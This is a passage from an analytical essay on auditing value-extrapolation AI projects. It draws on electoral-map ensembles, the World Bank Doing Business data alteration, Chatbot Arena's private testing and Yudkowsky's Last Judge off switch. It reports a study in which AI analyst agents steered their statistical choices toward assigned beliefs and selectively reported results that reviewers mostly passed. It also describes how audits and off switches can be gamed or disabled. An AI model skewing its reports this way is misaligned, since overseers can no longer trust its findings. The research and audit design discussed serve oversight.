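Chikina and colleagues call the definition of a valid map a "thorny legal question", and defenders of a map can always object that the ensemble left out a criterion they cared about. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025) tested how much the definition matters by building 315 ensembles for the legislative chambers of seven states. Varying the allowed population difference between districts had almost no effect on the partisan results. The version of the map-drawing algorithm and the rules for keeping counties whole did affect them, so an expert who picks those settings can influence the audit's result.

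Researchers can rerun the simulation with different settings, but this takes a lot of computing. *Generalized Sequential Monte Carlo Sampling for Redistricting Simulation* (2026) offers a way to estimate the effect of small changes, but not large ones, from a single ensemble of maps. If a setting makes districts more compact, the researcher checks whether the more compact maps in the ensemble also give one party more seats. In Pennsylvania the correlation was weak, so a small change in the setting would hardly have affected the partisan conclusion.

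A better answer to the objection is to build the ensemble from alternatives that fit the designers' own reasons. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) compared Ohio's official maps with three ensembles, two of which kept counties and towns whole to the same degree as the official maps of 2021–22 and 2025. The three ensembles differed a lot in geography but very little in election results, and the official maps were outliers in all of them. Respect for county and town boundaries therefore can't explain the maps' partisan lean. An auditor of value aggregation could do the same. If designers say they excluded remote people because of the cost of reaching them, the auditor can check whether other exclusions that save as much money would favour the designers equally.

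### Ensembles in court

American courts have accepted the mathematics more readily than the conclusions people draw from it. Expert testimony in the 2018 case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court struck down the state's map included evidence from the test by Chikina and colleagues. A year later, in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, though state courts still can. The majority saw no legal standard for how much partisanship is too much. An ensemble can't supply that standard, because it only measures how unusual a map is.

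In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), it was the state that relied on ensembles. One of Alabama's seven districts was majority-Black, and challengers argued that Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects the voting power of racial minorities, required a second. Alabama wanted the courts to compare its map with computer-drawn maps that ignored race. The Supreme Court ruled against Alabama 5–4 and refused to make such maps the benchmark. It also objected that the simulations in evidence left out some of Alabama's own rules, including the one about keeping communities together.

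The Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* gives states more control over which alternative maps theirs are compared with. The Court voted six to three to strike down a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black district as a racial gerrymander. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) reported that the decision kept Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act but "all but guts" the Act. According to *Docket 24-109*, an unofficial summary of the case, challengers who offer alternative maps under Section 2 must now meet all of the state's stated political goals. If one of those goals is to protect a party's ten seats, every alternative must protect them too, so the comparison can't show whether that goal disadvantaged anyone. Builders of a value-aggregation system would be similarly shielded from an audit if they could decide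 which configurations count as reasonable.

### The World Bank's Doing Business index

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easily a firm could register property, pay taxes and deal with other regulations. Governments designed reforms around the ranking. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, apologised to Chile in a newspaper interview and hinted that politics had influenced changes in the method. Chile's rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, risen under the conservative Sebastián Piñera, and fallen again when Bachelet returned. Romer soon withdrew the suggestion of manipulation.

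Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, used the Bank's public data to recalculate the ranks from 2006 to 2018 with the same indicators and countries throughout. Chile's rise and fall largely disappeared. For most other countries, the published and recalculated ranks differed much less than for Chile.

Romer did a similar calculation for the last five editions in a blog post, *Doing Business*. With the variables held fixed, Chile fell five places, compared with 21 to 23 places in the published ranks. Romer warned that other fixed methods would give different ranks. Between the last two editions, Chile's rank rose under one fixed method and fell under another.

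Sandefur and Wadhwa then examined India in the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018). Critics had complained that their first approach discarded useful new indicators, so they kept those and adjusted the scores to remove jumps caused by the change in method. For example, India scored 81.25 for access to credit under the old method and 65 under the new one in the same year, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 81.25/65, or 1.25. India's official rise of 30 places shrank to seven, and then to five after a reader found an error in their published code. The adjustment hardly changed India's overall scores, but so many countries have similar scores that a small difference can cause a large change in rank.

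The Bank's reply came from Shanta Devarajan, a senior director, in the Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018). Devarajan argued that the Bank had improved the method after an outside review and wide consultation, and that a different method would unsurprisingly give different ranks. This is a fair reply to any claim that the old method was the right one, since the old indicators ignored factors such as the reliability of the electricity supply. It doesn't address whether the Bank's staff knew whom the changes would hurt. Sandefur and Wadhwa thought the political pattern was probably a coincidence, but they suspected that the staff would have looked again at the same innocent changes if they had put Chile in first place.

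Morck and Shou (2018) had more access for *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*. The Bank gave them the original survey answers for Chile and 12 other economies in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. They recalculated the scores by hand and found no manipulation. Of 11 changes to individual indicators, seven were worse for Chile than for the average economy, and four were better. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that bad for Chile would happen 27% of the time. The changes typically moved Chile's overall score by 1.0 points and the average economy's by 1.6, so Chile doesn't appear to have been targeted.

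### What only internal records showed

Morck and Shou reported in June 2018 that they had found no evidence of improper conduct towards Chile "or any other country". By then, the Bank had already published altered scores for China in the 2018 edition, but Morck and Shou's audit covered neither China nor that edition. Sandefur and Wadhwa did include the 2018 edition, but they started from the published scores, so any calculation they made would have included the false data.

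The World Bank's management learned of the alteration in June 2020, when members of the Doing Business team reported it, according to the Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*. The Bank then hired a law firm to find out how it had happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for a method that would suit China. At the time, the Bank was negotiating a capital increase in which China had an important part. China had ranked 78th the year before and was about to drop to 85th.

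| Option | Effect on China | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | Up to 70th | The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected it for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Unknown | The team had no data for Macao |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Higher rank | Staff dropped it because it would also raise other countries |
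| Change three of China's data points | Up to 78th | The team adopted it |

Insiders used the results of this sensitivity analysis to choose the outcome. An outsider could have noticed the first three options, because each would have changed a published rule or added another city's data. The team instead looked for data points that were open to reasonable doubt and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. One concerned a law that experts disagreed about and that existed only in China, so giving it more credit changed no other country's data. Even an auditor with the survey answers might have accepted the change as a matter of judgement.

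Internal records also matter when the change is public. In the 2020 edition, a director brought forward a planned change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Anyone could have recalculated the scores under the old method to see which countries lost, but the investigators had to ask people why the change came early. The director said the new method was more accurate.

Machen and colleagues collected about five million documents, reviewed 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people. Some evidence may be missing, because the Bank wiped phones when employees left or changed devices. Many of the staff said they had feared retaliation, and the team complained to management only after the director had left. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported that Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. The Bank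 corrected China's rank to 85th in December 2020, more than three years after publishing the wrong one, and ended the report in 2021.

### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

A recount described earlier could change Chatbot Arena's ranking by removing two votes. The site relies on AI companies to supply the models it compares, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how its operators treated those companies. The researchers combined public records of votes and rankings with battles they had collected from the site and data their own company had received as a participant, covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models in all. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake too, which they disclosed.

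"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten between January and March 2025. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of several will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

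Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models without telling the operators. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The size of the advantage in their simulations is less clear, because the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

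A free choice among 27 versions is about 4.8 bits of influence in Yudkowsky's terms, more than the four bits he warned against. Much of that influence may be harmless, since a company that picks the version voters really like best improves its product, at least for those voters. But if the version it picks scored highest only by luck, the company gets a better score without improving the product.

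The operators also showed some companies' models to voters far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with 3.3% for one from Reka, a small startup. A company whose models appear more often collects more of users' questions, which it can use in training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site.

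| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins against a rival model on questions from the site | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training helped with the kind of question found on the site, but not with general knowledge. An AI judge decided the wins in this experiment, although its verdicts on these questions usually agree closely with the site's human rankings.

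Models also left the leaderboard without notice. The operators officially listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. This affected 80% of closed models and almost 90% of those that anyone can download. The gap between the two groups was much larger in how often their models appeared. Retirement can still distort the ranking, since the questions change over time and a retired model keeps a score based on old ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the others.

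The operators disputed the paper, replying that it contained factual errors, that any company could submit models for private testing, and that a company which chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use. Letting every company test privately wouldn't be favouritism if they all knew they could, but Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers had known. Equal access also wouldn't remove the bias that arises when a company picks its luckiest score. The operators could remove that bias by ranking each model only on votes cast after the company had chosen it.

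Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of other companies' private versions, so they could show that Meta could have picked a lucky score, but not whether it did or how much it gained. They suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through separate decisions and concessions to large companies, and they don't accuse the operators of planning them.

### A project that runs only once

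The table compares what the auditors could do in each case.

| Case | What they varied | Access | What they detected | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral maps | District lines | Public votes and boundaries | Official maps far outside the usual range | Motive |
| Doing Business, reruns | Indicators, countries and links between years | Public scores | Changes in rank that came from the method | Altered data and motive |
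| Doing Business, investigation | Nothing; they traced what insiders had varied | Internal documents and interviews | Who changed the data, and the pressure behind it | Anything on the wiped phones |
| Chatbot Arena | Number of versions, training data and retirements | Public and scraped data, and a participant's own records | Private testing and unequal exposure | Scores of the private versions |

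Outsiders would have fewer ways to audit a value-extrapolation project. Sandefur and Wadhwa could compare 13 years of rankings, and they knew where to look because Chile's position had changed suddenly. Singh and colleagues could enter identical copies of a model because the leaderboard was still running and accepted new models. If a project extrapolates humanity's values once and acts on the result, outsiders will have no earlier result to compare it with and no second round in which to run an experiment.

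Electoral ensembles are the closest model because they compare a design with its alternatives and don't need its history. An auditor could make the same kind of comparison before the project runs. But anyone with public data can recount an election under a new map, whereas the builders may be the only ones with a machine that can extrapolate values under a new configuration. The law also limits which maps are valid, although people dispute the details. No law sets how far to extrapolate. With only a few dozen defensible configurations, the declared one could never stand out as sharply as Pennsylvania's map did.

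Even if the project runs only once, investigators could look for the kind of evidence that Machen and colleagues found. Builders who try several configurations and keep the one they like may leave behind messages, test results and colleagues who remember. The World Bank's investigators began looking more than three years after the false rank appeared, and the Bank could still correct it. But an AI that had already acted on humanity's extrapolated values might have made irreversible changes, so auditors would need the records, and staff who felt safe talking to auditors, before the run.

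## How an audit can be gamed, and the cost of looking at results

World Bank staff tried several ways of raising China's rank before settling on changes to its data that outsiders couldn't see. An auditor can likewise try different approaches until one gives the desired verdict, making each choice of which configurations to compare and how to score the outcome look reasonable. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) adds another danger, because anyone who reruns it sees what the future would be like under each configuration and may be tempted to pick one.

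### Steering a result without breaking a rule

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied what happens when analysts have opinions about the answer. Their analysts were AI agents, so they could record every analysis the agents tried, including the ones the agents didn't report. They chose four questions on which researchers disagree: the effects of immigration on public support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

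Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph giving it one of two opposing beliefs about the question. The instructions then told it to analyse the data rigorously, and didn't ask for any particular result. The experiment had four steps:

1. The agent fits ten statistical models to the data and records the results and its reasons.
2. It repeats this for ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view.
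3. It picks one of the 100 models as its final report.
4. Other AI agents check the report, repair it where they can, and pass or fail it.

Running 20 agents for each belief on each question produced 160 reports. Agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration reduces support for welfare, and agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real effect for the agents to find.

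Reviewers caught little of this. The AI reviewers passed 137 of the 160 reports, with no significant difference between the two sides. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them. This standard is lenient because the reviewers often disagreed and read only a structured summary of each analysis, though readers of a published paper usually have little more information.

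The two sides began with almost identical results. The gap between them grew from round to round as the agents saw their models' results, and grew again when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents with opposing beliefs ran nearly the same basic model, and both found a small negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence for its view. Only the pro-immigration agent, which disliked the result, acted on the reasonable suspicion that differences between countries had distorted it, and planned to compare each country with itself over time.

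Miao and colleagues then added agents with no stated belief and pooled every immigration model that passed review. This left 4,392 specifications, each a complete set of analytical choices, much like a configuration. About 71% gave a negative estimate. The measure of immigration mattered most. Counting the immigrants living in a country (the stock) multiplied the odds of a positive result by 0.11, while counting new arrivals (the flow) multiplied them by 5.3. Pooling all the countries multiplied the odds by 1.4, and comparing each country with itself multiplied them by 0.75, so the pro-immigration agent's correction would on average have worked against its side. Its side benefited instead from the measure of immigration, since the odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones.

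No single choice determined whether the result was positive or negative, but the combination of choices nearly did. Given the choices behind one positive and one negative result, a prediction program could correctly identify which was which 92% of the time. An analyst with some experience of the data might therefore know which choices would produce the result they wanted without running any analyses.

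### Whoever sets the range

To catch selective reporting, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, a close relative of the outlier rank. For a reported result t,

m(t) = 2 × min(share of specifications with results ≤ t, share with results ≥ t).

A low m-value means the result is unusually high or low. If the auditor knows which direction the builders prefer, the outlier rank is the share on that side alone.

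Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range, rising to 40% among the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the agents' range may also be too narrow. About a fifth of the human analyses of immigration used a type of model that none of the agents had tried. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), 150 agents analysing financial data also explored fewer methods than human teams had. If agents leave out ordinary human methods, honest human results can look extreme.

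The same weakness allows builders to hide an extreme choice in the middle of a range. Suppose the builders of the invented system declare the configuration that scores 0.675, which drops the remote people, counts allies double and extrapolates. Its rank among the original eight was 12.5%. The builders object that extrapolation is the whole purpose of the project, so configurations based on present values don't belong in the comparison. They add that experts disagree about how much the allies' credential should count, so the auditor should also try weights of five and ten.

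| Weight of each ally | Everyone included | Remote people dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.643 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.675 (declared) |
| 5 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.711 | 0.788 |

The new set also has eight configurations, but four of them favour the builders at least as much as the declared one does. The declared configuration's rank is therefore now 50%, even though the procedure and its outcome haven't changed.

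Critics can use the same trick against an innocent choice. Suppose the builders include everyone, weight everyone equally and extrapolate. This choice scores 0.54 and has a rank of 50% among the original eight. The critics argue that the remote people have been ignored for so long that they may deserve two, three or five times the usual weight. They compare these weights and equal weights, each with and without extrapolation. Every alternative scores below 0.54, so the builders' rank falls to 12.5%.

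Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas that ran 3.6 billion specifications and cast doubt on the robustness of political science. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, some because they violated the assumptions of the statistical method. The results were more stable without most of those. As in the disputes over electoral maps, the disagreement had shifted from the result to which alternatives should be included.

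### Sensitivity auditing

An auditor therefore has to examine who set the range and why. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, call this wider inquiry sensitivity auditing. The title comes from an Italian novel in which a priest tries to confuse a young man with Latin, and Saltelli and colleagues argue that people can use mathematical models the same way. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) lists the motives and power relations behind a model among the things to examine, along with its hidden assumptions and built-in values.

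Sensitivity auditing has seven rules. Saltelli and his co-authors wrote them for models used in public policy, but they carry over to value aggregation.

| Rule | A use in value aggregation |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of mathematics | Find out whether the formula for the weights explains the choice or just makes it harder to question |
| Hunt for assumptions | List what the builders took for granted, such as that each person has one consistent set of values |
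| Detect uncertainty that someone has played down | Check whether the builders narrowed a range to make the outcome look stable |
| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | Have the builders publish their own awkward reruns |
| Aim for transparency | Give outsiders what they need to reproduce the outcome |
| Do the right sums | Ask whether people want their values merged on this question at all |
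| Focus on the key question and vary everything together | Audit the decision the AI acts on, instead of an intermediate score |

The Dutch government asked its public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause each year if the suspected link were real. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5, in a country with about 110 cases a year. Other researchers later identified 35 assumptions behind that figure, some of them unstated, and ranked them at a workshop that included the institute's own experts. The assumptions likely to matter most were also among the hardest to justify. The most problematic ones were hidden in numbers that the institute had taken from other studies, so an auditor who varied only the institute's own calculations would have missed them.

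Saltelli and colleagues want the audit to be open to anyone who wants to help resolve an issue, with or without a credential. In the invented example, the remote people could challenge the claim that they are too expensive to survey. Participants may also reject the whole exercise. When stakeholders saw the roughly 30 steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a nuclear accident, they largely rejected the model as a guide to policy.

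These rules don't produce a number, so two honest auditors can follow them and disagree. Interested parties can also exploit them. Saltelli and colleagues cite tobacco companies that exaggerated doubts about the harm from smoking, and critics who suspected the US government of using demands for transparency to slow down regulation. A group that wanted to delay a value-aggregation project could keep finding more assumptions to question.

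### Errors that every rerun shares

Varying the parameters within their assumed ranges can't reveal an error that is present in every configuration. The safety model for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models. Its users assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Then investigators found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store. It could have got there so soon only if water moved at around three metres a year, 3,000 times the top of the assumed range. According to the account that Saltelli and colleagues cite, the model treated the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks.

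Suppose a value-extrapolation procedure contains one flawed model of human psychology that, after all the other steps, overstates everyone's support for A by 0.1. A's score is then 0.1 too high in each of the original eight configurations. The differences between the scores stay the same, and so do the sensitivity indices and the outlier ranks. But if A needs a score of 0.6 to win, it now wins in five of the eight configurations instead of two.

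To find such an error, the auditor needs something outside the procedure, such as a psychological model from an independent team, or real people whose reactions the procedure has tried to predict. The independent team might share the original team's misconceptions about people, however. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) instead tests a language model by altering its internal workings as well as its inputs. An auditor could use this method to change how the system represents anger, for example, and see whether the outcome changes. This would help only with the features the auditor thought to test.

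Reruns also can't measure the effect of a parameter that nobody has listed. In the invented population, for example, the order of averaging and extrapolating changed A's score. If nobody lists that order as a choice, every configuration will use the builders' order, and the audit won't show that the order matters. Reading the code line by line would reveal this choice, but it might not reveal one the builders made before they wrote any code, such as asking people about A and never mentioning a third option.

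### Stable and unfair, sensitive and honest

A stable outcome can still be unfair. If 95 people in 100 want to take the property of the other five, nearly any set of weights and any voting rule will give the same result, and the result may also stay the same at every extrapolation distance. The reruns would give some reassurance about the builders by showing that their choices made no difference, but they wouldn't reassure the five people who stand to lose their property.

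Stability can also come from a method that all the reruns share. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, reran a study which had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade with it more. The estimate was positive in all 144 combinations of choices they tried. But every combination identified coverage of China by searching for a short list of words, so the agreement doesn't show whether that search finds the right articles. Agreement between analysts can be weak evidence too. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents agreed much more after reading the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports.

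An outcome can be sensitive even though nobody has rigged it. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a published study in many reasonable ways, and only a few gave a similar outcome. How the analysts modelled time had a strong influence. The paper attributes the differences to the freedom researchers have, and does not suggest that anyone abused it. An outcome will also be sensitive whenever opinion is almost evenly divided, because any defensible rule will then disappoint about half the people. The auditor should report that the question is close and look elsewhere for evidence about the builders.

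### Checking and temptation

With CEV, even an accurate audit is dangerous. Each rerun shows its viewers a possible future, and those with any power over the project can argue for the configuration whose future they like. An audit of the 36 configurations described at the start would show 36 futures, more than twice the 16 that Yudkowsky warned against.

Arbital illustrates the trade-off by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built a CEV. If they look at the result before running it, they will be horrified by a future without glorious deaths in battle and may override it. If they don't look, they may miss a mistake in their design, and the AI may turn their world into paperclips.

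Yudkowsky doubts that present people are good judges of what they would see. Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by much of the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists, who might have been glad to see slavery gone, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Yudkowsky is certain that something in humanity's future will horrify us too, even if that future is good. A viewer's disgust is therefore weak evidence of an error. But an audit without viewers would miss the errors that viewers would have been right to find disgusting.

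Yudkowsky's compromise is to let people stop the AI but not redirect it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers could appoint a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the extrapolated outcome and gives a one-bit answer, yes or no. Arbital suggests that nothing else should reach the programmers after a no, and imagines putting a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. This would stop the judge from telling anyone what to change, but it would also give the judge a strong personal reason to say yes.

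The Last Judge is best suited to catching obvious disasters. Yudkowsky gives a harder example, in which a future civilisation lets infants grow into something other than human beings, and the judge sees grieving parents alongside wise philosophical justifications. He admits that he would get some such questions wrong. The choice of judge is also a parameter, which the builders would probably set. To vary it, an auditor would have to show the future to several judges.

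If the judge were an extrapolated person, no living person would have to see the future, but Cederborg finds a serious problem with this in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. Suppose the designers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their attempt to extrapolate Steve produces something that isn't really a version of him. This being understands the mistake but approves anyway, because it feels that, not being human, it has no right to veto a human project. The real Steve doesn't object either, since he shares the designers' misunderstanding.

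Cederborg points out that requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the way the designers extrapolated it, as a safeguard, can make matters worse, because it screens out the judges who noticed a flaw in the method. Those judges matter most if the CEV relies on the same method. Even a sound off switch might be disabled. If it keeps stopping the AI while a more dangerous rival is close to launching, sensible people might decide that the switch is faulty.

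### The contributors' vote

Arbital has a different proposal for a case in which most people turn out to be selfish. It imagines that 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would accept a world where they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The people who paid for the AI, built it or chose not to oppose it might then regret handing over control. To let them refuse without looking at the result, Arbital suggests these steps:

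1. Extrapolate everyone on Earth, ignoring any concern they have about the coming check.
2. Extrapolate the contributors separately, and let them accept or reject everyone's result.
3. If they accept it, run it.
4. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but leave out the parts of people that would disregard others if they had the power to do so.
5. Let the extrapolated contributors accept or reject this fallback.
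6. If they reject it too, shut down safely and think again.

The contributors must decide whether each result is too horrible to allow, so the procedure removes any thought that they might do better by holding out for the next stage. The vote has only three possible outcomes, so it carries at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three tries. No living person sees the futures that the contributors reject.

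This still gives the contributors a power that nobody else has, and an auditor could detect it by swapping a contributor's values with an outsider's. The fallback also changes who is included, but only when the contributors dislike the first result. Arbital's defence is that people who would act without regard for others have no grounds to complain when others do the same to them. That is a decent answer to people who really are ruthless, but it doesn't help anyone the procedure has misclassified. Cederborg's objection also applies to the contributors' judgement, because that judgement is itself extrapolated, so an error in the method could affect both the result and the people checking it.

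An auditor could run the whole scheme on invented populations and count how often the vote changes the outcome. The vote works as a safety check if contributors reject only outcomes that are terrible for somebody, but it lets them steer the result if they also reject outcomes that are merely inconvenient for them.

### Letting opponents set the ranges

Builders can't make an extreme choice look moderate if their opponents choose the alternatives it is compared with. In the invented example, the declared configuration's score of 0.675 ranked at 50% in the builders' set. If the auditor adds that configuration to the eight that the critics proposed, its rank is one in nine, or 11%. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the verdict depends on the choice of alternatives.

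The critics can now game the audit, as the builders could before. They can add absurd configurations to make the outcome look unstable, or one-sided ones to make it look rigged. The auditor can limit this by asking people who haven't seen the scores to remove indefensible configurations from both the builders' and the critics' lists. A harder problem is that the two sides may share an interest. If the builders' main opponents are another powerful group, neither side may propose giving the remote people more weight, so the remote people need to be able to add configurations themselves.

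### Fixing the configurations in advance

*Making Uncertainty Visible* recommends registering the most important combinations before the analysis, because choosing them is another chance to steer the result. The behavior of the agents with opposing beliefs supports this advice, since they differed very little until they had seen some results. If the builders and the auditor commit to their lists before the first run, neither can look for a more favorable list afterwards.

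Gao and Xiao divide the audit among four AI agents. The first lists the choices that researchers could have made in a published paper, and the second decides which are valid before anyone has calculated a result. The third runs the valid combinations, and the fourth checks the work. In tests on ten papers, the choices most able to overturn a conclusion were mostly ones not mentioned in the paper. Five of the papers contained claims of robustness that their own data didn't support.

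Fixing only part of the design in advance achieves much less. When Miao and colleagues told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, a similar gap between the two sides remained. Even a complete list does not protect against builders who ran private tests before registering it, or who can predict the results well enough without running them. Auditors may also find an error halfway through that requires them to depart from the list. One safeguard would be to allow a repair only if the auditors can explain the error without mentioning the outcome.

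### Testing on invented populations

An auditor can rerun the procedure on invented people without showing anyone humanity's actual future. The auditor can repeat the runs freely, give these people all the same opinion, or add hostile people to test the default. These tests can expose unequal weights, a dangerous default or a coding mistake, and the builders learn little about which configuration would suit them in reality.

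For the same reason, the tests can't show whether the declared configuration suits the builders in reality. Dropping the remote people raised A's score only because they liked A less than the others did. In an invented population where remote people hold the same mix of views as everyone else, leaving them out changes nothing, so the test doesn't detect a problem. The auditor could make the invented people resemble the real ones, but the more closely they do, the more the results reveal about the real future.

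Simulating people in detail requires additional design choices. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests how far the results of simulated societies depend on settings such as how many rounds the characters remember and how many posts they see. It recommends registering these settings and limiting any conclusions to the settings tested. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns against treating an invented persona as equivalent to a measured population. An audit that uses invented people is therefore most reliable as a test of the aggregation procedure.

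### Releasing only summary figures

The auditor could instead run the configurations on people's real values inside a sealed system and release only the range of builder advantage, the sensitivity indices and the outlier rank. Viewers would learn whether the choices matter and whether the declared configuration is unusual, without seeing any of the futures.

Summary figures can hide serious errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two groups' preferences still gets the overall figure of 50% right. To expose this error, the auditor would have to release figures for each group, and every extra figure reveals more about the outcome. To calculate builder advantage, the sealed system also needs an account of what the builders want, which they could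 misstate. Outsiders can't check the figures, so they have to trust whoever controls the system.

Even one figure from the audit can help the builders steer the outcome. A rank among 36 configurations can carry up to 5.2 bits of information, compared with one bit from the Last Judge. If the builders learn that their configuration ranks near the bottom of their own preferences, they have a reason to withdraw it and declare another. The auditor could limit the disclosure to one bit by agreeing on a threshold with the builders' opponents in advance and announcing only whether the declared configuration passes.

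Even one bit is too much if the builders can retry without limit, since they can keep submitting configurations until one passes. A limit on attempts also protects against honest mistakes. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries to define CEV, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.
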